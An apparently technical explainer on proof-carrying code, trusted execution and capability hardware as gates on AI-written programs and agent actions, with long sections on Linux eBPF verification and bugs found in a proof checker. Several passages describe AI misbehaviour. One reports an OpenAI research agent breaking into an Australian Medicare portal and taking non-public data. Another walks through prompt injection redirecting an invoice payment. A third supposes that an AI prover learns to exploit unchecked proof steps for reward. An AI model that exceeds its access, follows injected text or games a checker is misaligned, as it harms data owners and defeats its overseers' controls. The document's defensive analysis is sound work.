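# Proof-carrying code, trusted execution and capability hardware as gates on AI-written programs and AI agents' actions

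## What a gate on a program or an action has to decide

Proof-carrying code, trusted execution environments and capability hardware are three ways of controlling what software may do. Proof-carrying code is a program delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys rules set by the recipient. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and lets an outsider find out which program is inside. Capability hardware is a processor in which every pointer (the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory) carries limits that the program cannot widen.

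Proof-carrying code, trusted execution and capability hardware all came out of computer security research, well before today's AI systems. They matter for AI because AI systems now write programs that people run, and they act on people's behalf by sending files, changing records and paying bills. Each could serve as a gate, meaning a mechanism that every program or action must pass before it runs and that the party being checked cannot avoid.

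### The agent loop

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions, having software carry them out and reading the results. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop for Codex, the company's programming agent. Software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness, puts the user's request into the text the model reads. The model then produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to perform an operation such as opening a file. The harness performs the operation and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes this loop as common to all AI agents.

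The model only emits text. That text can't affect a file or a bank account until ordinary software acts on it, so a check can run between the request and its execution.

A gate may have to check either a program or a single action. When an AI has written a program for someone else to run, the text is fixed, a checker can examine all of it, and one examination can cover every later run. An agent's request for a single action, such as a payment, contains only a tool's name and a few values. Whether the action is acceptable depends on facts outside the request, such as how much the company has already spent this month and who owns the receiving account.

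Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) argue in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that telling an agent its limits cannot make it comply, because instructions and agreements are only text. Having a person approve every action would enforce the limits, but it would defeat much of the purpose of delegating. Training an agent to follow human intentions makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it. Their proposal would require agents to prove that each tool call is acceptable.

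In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the agent could also write files to an internal server, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

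### Behaviour, identity and reach

One might want a gate to decide whether a program obeys the policy, whether it is the program we approved, and what it can reach while it runs.

A proof is a formal argument about the program's behaviour, which the author supplies along with the code. Before the code runs, a program called a proof checker tests whether each step of the argument follows the rules of a logic, and accepts or rejects the proof.

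Attestation identifies the program. A TEE's hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into it, called a measurement, and signs a report that gives the measurement and identifies the platform. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of TEEs for AI agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) explain that a remote party usually uses attestation to confirm that the expected code is running on genuine hardware, with known firmware and patches, before sending it anything sensitive.

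Capabilities limit what a program can access. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and fixes what its holder may do with it. In capability hardware, it is a pointer with bounds and permissions. A compartment is a part of a program that can access only what its capabilities allow. Capability hardware checks each access while the program runs, so it is a gate on individual accesses and does not decide whether the program should start.

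Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A correct proof about a program does not help if the machine's operator has secretly substituted another program, and a program allowed to write only one file can still ruin that file.

### Signatures and proofs

Most software distribution already relies on a different check, the digital signature. The publisher signs a hash of the program with a private key, and the recipient's machine verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved these exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since.

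The recipient learns nothing from a valid signature about what the code does. The signature still verifies if the publisher's engineers overlooked a flaw, or if an AI wrote the code and nobody read it closely. The recipient is therefore relying on the signer's care, and anyone who steals the key can produce signatures that are just as valid.

A recipient who can check a proof does not need to rely on the supplier's reputation. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) assumes that the recipient does not trust whoever supplied the proof. The checker examines only the code and the proof, so a valid proof from a stranger or an AI system is as good as one from a respected firm. Attestation identifies the running code very exactly, but, as with a signature, somebody must have decided by other means that the code deserved approval.

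### Stating the rule and trusting the checker

A proof needs an exact claim to prove. A specification is a formal statement of what a program should do. A safety policy is a kind of specification in which whoever runs the program states precisely what the program must never do. The short policy that Appel and colleagues used for programs on Sparc processors requires that a program never execute an illegal instruction and never read or write memory outside a given range of addresses.

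That sentence took 1,865 lines to write out in logic. Only 105 lines state the policy itself. Another 1,465 describe how the Sparc processor decodes and executes instructions, because a claim about what a program does on a Sparc has no meaning without a definition of the Sparc. The rest set up the logic and arithmetic. The recipient has to control all of it. If the supplier could choose the theorem, it could prove something true but irrelevant, and in the paper's words, "An accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem." A supplier who could add axioms could add one from which everything follows.

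The policy also doesn't require the program to do anything useful. A program that loops forever and computes nothing satisfies it, and so does a payroll program that pays everyone the wrong amount. A fuller specification could rule these out, but someone would have to write it correctly.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. People try to keep it small because a bug anywhere in it can void the guarantee. The checker and specification built by Appel and colleagues come to under 2,700 lines. They compare this with 50,000 to 200,000 lines for Java virtual machines, which also check code from untrusted sources, and 36,000 for SpecialJ, an earlier proof-carrying system. They also cite a study of early Java-enabled browsers that found about one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the small checker would have roughly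 one such bug and the virtual machines between 17 and 67. Line counts are a crude measure, and a checker built to be readable presumably has fewer bugs per line than a 1990s browser.

These figures cover only software. The processor must also behave as the specification describes. TEEs and capability hardware depend even more on the processor, because it does the isolating and checking itself.

### The reference monitor

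A correct check is useless if requests can bypass it. The standard account of what is needed comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Guards and locked rooms keep outsiders away from a machine, but the report's concern was a legitimate user who writes programs to take it over.

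Anderson's report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what each user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

1. It must be tamper-proof. If someone can alter it, its verdicts mean nothing.
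2. It must always be in the path. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery, and has to meet the same standards.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". Without that, nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The report applied these requirements to a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined a user's program to its own area of memory. But the program needed the operating system for essential jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always applied. The operating system as a whole could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse.

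The US government's current security catalogue still repeats these requirements almost word for word, in a control that CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces. *General reference monitor concept*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, extends the idea to any mechanism that enforces a constraint.

These requirements are quite demanding when applied to agents. Anyone whose text an agent reads can tamper with a rule in its instructions. A carefully supervised payment tool does not meet the second requirement if the agent could also reach the bank through an unrestricted network connection. A second language model that judges the first one's requests may well catch a lot, but it is hard to see how a network with billions of parameters could count as small enough to analyse.

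### Who might be at fault

How much a gate must withstand depends on who is misbehaving. Five cases recur.

- A mistaken agent. It is working on the right task and gets something wrong, and no outsider has a hand in it.
- An agent redirected by prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions. The outsider needs only a way to put something in front of the agent. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw through which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data without any action by the user.
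- A malicious code author, human or AI, who writes a program to harm whoever runs it and may study the checker for holes. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a milder relative, the shopping agent supplied by another company that favours its owner's products.
- The machine's operator, for instance a cloud provider or a rogue administrator. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines, can ordinarily read a model's weights and a user's data whatever protections the applications have.
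- A person with physical access to the machine. Anderson explicitly left physical security out of the reference monitor, together with user authentication and hardware faults.

Proofs and capabilities are useful against mistaken agents, hijacked agents and malicious authors because neither depends on motive. The checker that Ciliberto and colleagues propose rejects a call caused by an injected message because the call breaks a rule, without detecting that the agent was deceived. Neither technology does much against an operator who can switch the checker off, which is the case TEEs are designed for. Physical access is the hardest to defend against, since all three technologies depend on hardware working as designed.

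### A script and an invoice

Suppose an office agent has two jobs. First, it writes a script that removes duplicate rows from a file of sales records and puts the dates into one format, and it runs the script on a rented cloud machine. Then it pays a supplier's invoice for €4,200.

The company's safety policy might require the script to read only the sales file, write only the cleaned copy and never open a network connection. A proof checker can establish before the script runs that it will comply with this policy on every possible input. But a script that wrongly deletes all refunds would still pass. To catch that error, the company would need to specify the cleaning itself, for example by requiring that a row be deleted only if an identical row remains.

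Capabilities could enforce much the same limits without a proof. The script receives references only to the sales file and the output file, so any attempt to open the payroll records fails. Capabilities would not catch the deleted refunds either.

Attestation lets the company confirm that the rented machine is running the approved harness and proof checker inside a TEE that shuts out the cloud provider. It works less well for the script, because the agent wrote it minutes ago and nobody has approved its measurement. And if the measurement covers only a general-purpose interpreter, which later loads the script as data, the attestation report contains no information about the script.

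Now suppose the invoice contains an instruction to send the money to a different account, and the agent follows it. Attestation does not detect this, because the hijacked agent is still running the same software and so its measurement has not changed. Capability hardware can stop the agent's other code from reaching the payment key in memory, but it works only with addresses and permissions, so any check on the payee or amount has to be done by software above it.

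A proof requirement on the payment call stops this payment if the policy requires the payee to be on the approved list and the month's total to stay within budget. The agent cannot prove that the new account is on the list, because it isn't. If the fraudster had first got the account onto the list, that statement would be true and the payment would go through.

An inflated invoice from a genuine supplier would also pass if it was within budget, as would an invoice for goods that never arrived. Deliveries happen in a warehouse, so someone has to record them before any gate can check a payment against that record.

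## How proof-carrying code works

Proof-carrying code began as a way to run untrusted code safely in the kernel, the core of an operating system. Some applications run faster if they can install a little of their own code there, but code in the kernel can normally overwrite anything in memory. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a kernel could check the proof supplied with a piece of machine code, then run the code at full speed with no further checks.

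### From the policy to the first run

The recipient starts by publishing a safety policy. Its main part is a verification-condition generator, a program that reads a piece of code and computes a verification condition, which is a logical formula whose truth implies that the code obeys the policy. The policy also lists the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use, including facts about 64-bit arithmetic. Finally it gives a precondition, a statement about registers and memory that the recipient promises to make true whenever it calls the program. (A register is a storage slot inside the processor.)

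The producer runs the generator on the finished program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the code and the proof together. The recipient runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received instead of taking the formula from the producer. If the proof is valid for the recomputed formula, the recipient can run the code as often as it likes without checking again.

### A seven-instruction example

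Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel table that has one entry for each user process. Each entry holds a tag word and a data word, eight bytes apart. Users may install code that works on their own entry, and the kernel calls that code with the entry's address in register r0. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is nonzero. It may not write the tag or access any other entry.

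Write mem[a] for the contents of memory at address a, ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies". The precondition is then

readable(r0) ∧ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ (mem[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

together with the condition that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value. No other address appears in the formula, so a proof has no way to establish that any other address is readable or writable. That is how the policy protects the rest of the table.

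The user's program adds one to the data word if the tag permits it. The generator works backwards from the last instruction and computes what must be true just before each instruction runs.

| | Instruction | Condition just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)) |
| 2 | r0 := mem[r0 + 8] (load the data) | readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
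| 3 | r2 := mem[r1 − 8] (load the tag) | readable(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0, jump to 7 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 6 | mem[r1] := r0 (store the data) | writable(r1) |
| 7 | return | true |

This policy doesn't restrict the final state, so the condition at the return is "true". The store at 6 adds the condition that its address be writable. The branch at 5 needs one condition for each outcome. If r2 is zero, the program jumps to the return, where nothing remains to prove. Otherwise it continues to the store, so writable(r1) must hold.

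Instruction 4 changes r0, which does not occur in the condition at that point, so the condition stays the same. The load at 3 adds the requirement that its own address be readable and replaces r2 in the condition with the value it loads, mem[r1 − 8]. Instruction 1 replaces every r1 with r0 + 8.

The verification condition for the whole program is that the precondition, Pre, implies the condition at instruction 1, whatever the registers and memory contain. With ∀ for "for all", it is

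∀r0 ∀mem. Pre ⇒ readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

Once r0 + 8 − 8 is simplified to r0, every part of the conclusion matches a part of the precondition. This simplification is obvious to a person, but the formal proof needs a rule for it. Register arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴, so the equation holds only if r0 started as a valid register value, and the precondition therefore requires this. A simple theorem prover found the whole proof automatically, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds.

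If the programmer had forgotten the branch, the condition would require writable(r0 + 8) for every tag value. The precondition guarantees that only for a nonzero tag, so the producer would have no proof to send.

Necula and Lee deliberately made the program awkward to show that hand optimisation need not hinder a proof. It increments the data before testing the tag and reuses r0 for a different purpose halfway through.

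### What the proof guarantees

To give "safe" an exact meaning, Necula and Lee define an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. Before each load or store, the imaginary machine tests whether the program may use that address, and if the test fails the machine is stuck, with no next state. Write s → s′ if one instruction takes the machine from state s to state s′, and s ↠ s′ if some number of instructions does (possibly none). Their safety theorem is that if the rules prove

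∀r0 … ∀r10 ∀mem. Pre ⇒ VC

where VC is the condition at the first instruction, then for all states s₀ and s

Pre(s₀) ∧ (s₀ ↠ s) ⇒ (s is at a return ∧ Post(s)) ∨ (there is an s′ with s → s′)

Here ∨ means "or", and Post is the postcondition, any demand the policy makes on the final state. If a program has a proof and the recipient starts it as promised, it always either has finished properly or can take another step. It never gets stuck, so none of the tests fails. The real Alpha has no such tests, but leaving out tests that always succeed changes nothing.

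The same check protects the recipient if somebody tampers with the file in transit. Changing the code usually changes the verification condition, so the old proof no longer proves it. Changing the proof either makes one of its steps invalid or turns it into a proof of some other formula. An attacker who changes both and still passes the check has written a new program with a valid proof, so that program is also safe.

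A program that passes the check may not be the one the producer wrote. Suppose someone alters instruction 4 so that the counter goes up by two instead of one. The verification condition doesn't depend on the stored value, so it stays the same and the original proof still passes. A recipient who wants to detect such changes also needs a digital signature. In the textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula describes proofs and signatures as complementary for much this reason.

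### Checking a proof by checking types

Many programming languages give every value a type, such as number or text, and a type checker rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. The proof checker in Necula and Lee's system is a type checker for the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small formal language in which each formula has a corresponding type and a proof of the formula is an expression of that type.

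In LF, the rule that lets us conclude B from "A implies B" and A is a function that takes proofs of those two premises and returns a proof of B. Giving it a proof of C where it needs a proof of A is a type error, like asking for the square root of a word. A complete proof is one large expression built from such functions, and it is valid if its type corresponds to the verification condition.

The first checker was about five pages of C, short enough that a recipient who didn't trust it could write another. Simple type checking can also handle much larger proofs. Appel and colleagues checked a sample proof of 287,285 lines in 9.4 seconds on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

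Proofs written in plain LF repeat the same formulas many times. In Necula's example, a proof that joins n copies of a formula with "and" may contain as many as n²/2 copies of it. He left most copies out and had the checker fill them in from the verification condition. To keep the checker simpler, Appel and colleagues accepted larger files and stored proofs as graphs in which a repeated part appears once and other parts point to it.

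### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that decide whether an application wants a packet arriving from a network. The kernel runs a filter on every packet, so speed matters. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards. Without backward jumps, a filter can't loop, so it must finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language.

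| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | One-time check (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They compared the proof-carrying filters with three other ways of running untrusted filters. The Berkeley Packet Filter, the ancestor of a system now in the Linux kernel, interprets the filter and checks each memory access as it happens. It was about ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Modula-3 is a type-safe language whose compiler inserts bounds checks. The compiler could not remove most of these checks because the type system had no way to express that every packet is at least 64 bytes long. Software fault isolation adds checks to the machine code itself,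 and the proof-carrying filters ran about 25% faster than filters protected this way. The comparison favored fault isolation, because its filters could read anywhere in a 2,048-byte block, even past the end of the packet.

Checking the proof takes time at the start, but the filter then runs faster than the alternatives. For filter 4, the time saved matched the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreted filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets a second, that is roughly 1, 10 and 28 seconds of traffic.

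The measurements were made on a 175 MHz Alpha workstation with a recording of 200,000 packets, so the absolute times have little bearing on current machines. The large gain over interpretation would also shrink if the kernel compiled filters before running them. Other researchers were already compiling filters in 1996, but Necula and Lee did not measure that approach.

The gap in time between finding and checking a proof is more likely to carry over. Finding a proof for a packet filter took 5 to 10 seconds when the prover ran without help, thousands of times longer than checking it. The prover was "admittedly a toy" and sometimes stopped until the programmer supplied a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

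Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A written proof specifies which rule each step uses and what the rule applies to, so the checker only has to go through it once. A prover has to choose among many rules at each step and may have to invent intermediate statements that are not in the problem. No algorithm can do this for every formula. Proof-carrying code leaves finding the proof to the producer, who at least knows why the program should be safe. A producer who is stuck can add a run-time test to the program, which supplies the missing fact but slows the program slightly.

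Proofs can also in principle grow exponentially in size when a program has a long series of conditional branches and no loops. Necula and Lee did not see this in their experiments, but they suspected that was because they were writing small programs by hand.

### Loops and certifying compilers

Computing conditions backwards through a loop would never end, because each pass leads back to another. The usual remedy is a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time execution reaches the start of the loop. The generator cuts the program at that point and requires separate proofs. One shows that the invariant holds when execution first reaches the loop. Another shows that if the invariant holds at the start of a pass, everything the program does during that pass is safe and the invariant holds again at the start of the next. Together they prove by induction that every pass is safe.

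*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) uses the example of a loop that adds up the elements of an array, with a counter i that starts at zero. The invariant includes i ≥ 0, and the loop's test ensures that i is less than the array's length. Element i therefore lies inside the array, so the program can read it without a bounds check. The untrusted producer supplies the invariant, but a false invariant does no harm because one of the required proofs will not exist.

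Somebody has to think of the invariant, and in their first paper Necula and Lee called this the main obstacle to producing proofs automatically. They tried one program with a loop, a 39-instruction routine that computes a checksum for packet headers, and had to write its invariant by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the kernel's standard C version, and checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds.

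A certifying compiler avoids the handwork when the policy is type safety. A compiler for a type-safe language already tracks each variable's type, so it can write out which registers hold which types at the start of every loop. Type safety needs no other loop invariant. The 1998 compiler, Touchstone, translated a type-safe subset of C. For many programs, its output was as fast as that of two standard C compilers at full optimisation, or within 15% of it. *A Proof-Carrying Code Architecture for Java* (Colby, Lee and Necula, 2000) describes a certifying compiler for Java on Intel processors, with proofs that added 10 to 40% to the size of the code. The prototype did not yet support threads or loading new classes while a program runs.

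The recipient is safe even if the compiler and prover have bugs. A bug in either can produce a file that fails the check, but this only inconveniences the producer. Failed proofs also helped Necula and Lee find bugs in their compiler, because the vast majority of those bugs produced unsafe code in at least one test program.

### Removing the generator from the trusted base

The recipient does rely on the generator. Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, objected that the Java system's generator was itself 23,000 lines of C. If the generator has a bug, the producer and recipient both compute the wrong formula. The producer may then supply a valid proof of a formula that does not imply safety, and the checker will accept it.

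He had a similar worry about the axioms. The Java system had about 150 proof rules, according to Necula, and a recipient had to trust that they were sound. Researchers had proved such rules sound, but only on paper, and often for simplified versions of the rules in use.

One response is to prove the generator correct. MOBIUS, a European research project, did this for two generators for Java programs, showing that any formula they produce is justified by a more basic logic. Appel thought a machine-checked proof of a full-sized generator would be daunting, and he dispensed with the generator.

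In foundational proof-carrying code, the recipient writes a logical definition of what each machine instruction does. The definition deliberately leaves out any step that would break the policy, so a program that attempts one gets stuck, as on the imaginary Alpha. With ∃ for "there exists", a starting state s₀ is safe if

∀s. (s₀ ↠ s) ⇒ ∃s′. (s → s′)

A program is safe if it starts in a safe state wherever in memory the recipient loads it. The producer has to prove this from a few axioms of logic and arithmetic.

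The formula is very close to the conclusion of the 1996 safety theorem. Necula and Lee proved that theorem once, on paper, so the recipient had to trust both the paper proof and the C code that was supposed to match it. In Appel's version, the whole argument is in the file. The typing rules and the rules for loads, stores and branches become lemmas, which the producer proves and the checker checks with the rest of the proof.

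This leaves only the logic, the processor description, the policy and the checker in the trusted computing base, which is how Appel and colleagues later got it below 2,700 lines. It also lets producers adopt a new programming language and type system by proving the new rules and sending the proofs, without the recipient having to change anything.

The proofs take a great deal of work to write. By 2001 Appel and his colleagues had written about 30,000 lines of them and had been stuck for over a year on one problem, how to model data that a program can modify. *Interfacing Compilers, Proof Checkers, and Proofs for Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Wu, 2005) described a working prototype for the core of the programming language ML. The prototype had about 143,000 lines of proofs and definitions, not counting comments and blank lines, and drew on several doctoral theses, but the soundness proof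 was still only "nearly complete".

Most of that work is done once and serves every program. Wu's system uses a typed assembly language, in which the compiler labels each block of machine code with the types of the values the block requires in the registers. The large proof establishes that the typing rules are sound. Each new program then needs only its type labels, and the checker applies the rules to them. The checker took 2.19 seconds to check a program of 1,816 instructions on a 2.2 GHz Pentium 4.

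### Why the restricted forms spread

This kind of automation works because the policy is type safety and the compiler already has the necessary facts. Necula points out that the general method can go beyond type safety and, in principle, enforce any policy that an interpreter could enforce by testing a program as it runs. He describes a policy that lets a program read local files and send data over the network, but not send anything after it has read a file. The generator keeps a record of past calls and, at every send, requires a proof that the record contains no read.

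Ordinary type declarations don't record which calls a program has already made, so a person may have to write loop invariants about past calls and may also have to help with the proof. Necula expected this work to grow with the complexity of the policy, and considered the difficulty of producing annotations and proofs the method's most notable problem. Few software producers would do this work when they could sign a program in a moment.

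Java bytecode verification requires almost no work from programmers. Java compilers produce bytecode, an intermediate language that the recipient's machine checks before running it. Necula treats this as a simple form of proof-carrying code, in which the type declarations in the bytecode serve as the explanation of why it is safe. The compiler writes these declarations automatically, so a programmer can use Java for years without knowing they exist. Verification became a standard part of Java, and Microsoft's comparable platform, the Common Language Infrastructure, also has a verifier.

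Bytecode is easy to check because it combines operations. A single instruction computes an array element's address, tests that it is within bounds and reads the element. The verifier never has to work out that r0 + 8 − 8 is r0, or whether an earlier branch tested the tag. However, the bounds tests generally stay in the running program, and the recipient has to trust the bytecode interpreter or compiler.

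Typed assembly language goes further by checking the code after the compiler has optimised it, although early versions still treated array accesses and memory allocation as single units. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the approach could work in a large compiler with extensive optimisations.

All of these would let through the office agent's script that deletes every refund, because deleting a row is type-safe. If the company adopted the stricter policy that catches this error, a person or an AI prover would have to find an invariant for the loop that compares the rows.

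## Proof checking in the Linux kernel and the failures of proof checkers

Linux's modern successor to the packet filters of the 1996 experiment is eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter). It lets users load small programs into the running kernel to direct network traffic, record system activity and enforce security rules. Each server at Meta runs more than 50 of these programs, according to *eBPF Misbehavior Detection* (Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025). The programs arrive as bytecode, and a part of the kernel called the verifier checks each one before it runs. If the verifier accepts a program, the kernel usually translates it into machine code and runs it without repeating the safety checks.

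The verifier analyzes the program itself instead of requiring a proof from the author. It follows the paths through the program and tracks what each register could contain, using four ranges (signed and unsigned, for 32 and 64 bits) and a record of which individual bits are known. Before a memory access, it checks that every value in the range would be safe. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the verifier rejects some harmless programs.

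### Why the verifier rejects a safe program

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that stores two records one after the other in an 800-byte buffer. The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns u, which is the number of bytes written, or a negative number if the call failed. If u is negative, the program stops. Otherwise, a second call starts writing at position u and writes at most 800 − u bytes. The second record therefore ends at position u + (800 − u) = 800 at the latest, whatever u is.

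The verifier records the starting position as a range from 0 to 800. It subtracts that range from 800 to get the range of the length, which is also 0 to 800. It then adds the largest start to the largest length, gets 1,600, and rejects the program because it might write past the end of the buffer. The start and the length can't both be 800, because the length is 800 minus the start, but the verifier stores the two ranges separately and doesn't record how they are related.

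A more powerful analysis could track relations between registers, but it would add a lot of code to the kernel and take longer to run, and a bug in that code could let an unsafe program through. Programmers usually rearrange correct code until the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues describe a similar rejection that took a kernel developer hours to debug.

### Asking for a proof only when the verifier is stuck

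Sun and Su's eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) keeps the existing verifier and adds proof-carrying code for the checks it can't settle. Sun (2025), in the patch letter *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, sets out the procedure. When a check fails, the kernel traces back through the instructions that affected the value in question and writes down exactly what they compute. From this it builds a formula stating that the program has reached this point and the access is unsafe. With ¬ for "not", the formula for the buffer is, in simplified form,

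0 ≤ u ≤ 800 ∧ ¬(u + (800 − u) ≤ 800)

If no value of u makes this true, the access is always safe. The kernel pauses verification and sends the formula to a program outside the kernel, which runs an SMT solver (software that searches for values satisfying a formula, or for a proof that there are none). The solver returns a proof, the kernel checks it, and the verifier continues with the corrected range.

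The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. It assumes the formula, which implies that u + (800 − u) is greater than 800. Other steps cancel u and −u, so the sum equals 800, which gives the contradiction 800 > 800. Most of the steps deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

Proofs can be much longer than the facts they establish. In one of Sun's examples, a program computes a value that can only be 0 or −134 and then tests whether it equals −136. The branch for −136 can never run, but the verifier's ranges allow it. The proof that this branch is unreachable takes 715 steps and about 17 kilobytes.

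As in Necula and Lee's system, the search for a proof happens outside the kernel, here in solvers of more than 500,000 lines. The checker inside the kernel has about 5,000 lines and 50 rules, and checks the proof in a single pass. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took about three seconds to check.

With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. Because the set contained only rejected programs, this result doesn't estimate the acceptance rate for eBPF programs in general. Many of the programs were also variants of one another. Sun had compiled the same sources with different compilers and settings to produce 1,588 files, then removed those that the verifier analysed in the same way. Alexei Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, replied that many of the failures looked similar. Sun agreed that many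 had similar causes, but gave further examples that small changes to the verifier would not easily fix.

### When to make the proof, and whether Linux will check it

BCF needs a solver when someone loads the program. Proof-Carrying BPF, a related system by Cai and Nagarakatte, moves this work to the compiler. The compiler runs its own copy of the verifier, finds the checks that will fail, and puts all the proofs into the program file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver, which is closer to the original idea of code that arrives with its proof. But the compiler has to predict exactly which proofs the kernel will require. A new version of the verifier might require different ones, which would make the stored proofs useless.

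Both systems are more modest than a plan researchers proposed at the Linux Plumbers Conference in 2021. The plan was to freeze the verifier and move most of its complexity out of the kernel, with machine-checked proofs to make this safe. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs in this line of work were very large and the project disbanded. BCF avoids much of this burden by leaving easy cases to the existing verifier.

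Others are still trying to replace the verifier's search altogether. *VEP* lets programmers annotate their C code with loop invariants and other claims, and carries both the claims and their proofs through compilation to a small checker in the kernel. It can prove that a program is safe and computes the right result, although complex programs still need handwritten annotations. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype whose proofs supply the loop invariants, so the kernel only has to check them. The prototype handles a subset of eBPF so far.

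None of this appears to have reached mainline Linux. Sun posted BCF as a request for comments in November 2025, and Starovoitov's reply began "This is not a review yet." The core developers met in May at bpfconf (2026), which had sessions on loops, dead branches and the signing of eBPF programs, but no session title mentioned proof checking. Cai and colleagues added BCF's patches to the Linux 6.19 kernel they used for testing.

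The maintainers have been addressing the same frustration in other ways. In August 2026, Linux 7.3 gained much clearer explanations of why the verifier rejected a program, according to the kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h*. Starovoitov wrote in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *eBPF Track* (2026) that the verifier still needed a "more fundamental rewrite". A rewrite could allow for proof checking, but until it is finished, anyone producing proofs for the verifier has to keep up with its changes.

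### Thirteen bugs in the checker

Sun argued that the checker would be easier to maintain than the verifier because its rules are independent. This helps reviewers, who can understand each rule without knowing the others, and adding a rule doesn't break the existing ones. But whoever writes the proof chooses which rules to use, so an attacker needs only one of the 50 rules to be wrong.

Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs when they tried to describe BCF's checker in formal logic. Some rules were unsound, meaning that they could derive a false conclusion from true premises. Some of these were correct for ordinary integers but not for wrap-around machine arithmetic. For some kinds of step, the checker accepted the proof's stated conclusion without testing it. The checker also lacked some checks on the inputs to rules, and it made invalid memory reads or writes inside the kernel.

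Cai and colleagues used several of these bugs to forge proofs that the checker accepted as refuting formulas that could be true, so an unsafe program could have passed a safety check. They confirmed this in a running kernel. Ordinary Linux machines were not exposed, because an attacker would have needed a kernel with the experimental patches, and Sun's patches enabled the feature only for privileged users.

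Sun had tested the checker on real programs and on a collection of formulas, and tools that look for memory errors had reported none. These tests mostly showed that the checker accepts valid proofs, which it does even when it leaves steps unchecked. In the proofs for 361 program files from BCF's own evaluation, 7.2% of the steps went unchecked. The proof for the 800-byte buffer also has an unchecked step.

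It's hard to notice when a gate has wrongly let something through. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2025) explained that automated testing tools are good at finding crashes and deadlocks, but a program that the eBPF verifier wrongly accepts may run without any visible error. The speakers proposed saving the ranges that the verifier expects and comparing them with the actual values while the program runs.

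This also matters if the proofs come from an AI system. If developers train the system by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts a proof, it could stumble on a step that the checker doesn't check and learn to use it, without anyone intending an attack.

### A checker with its own proof

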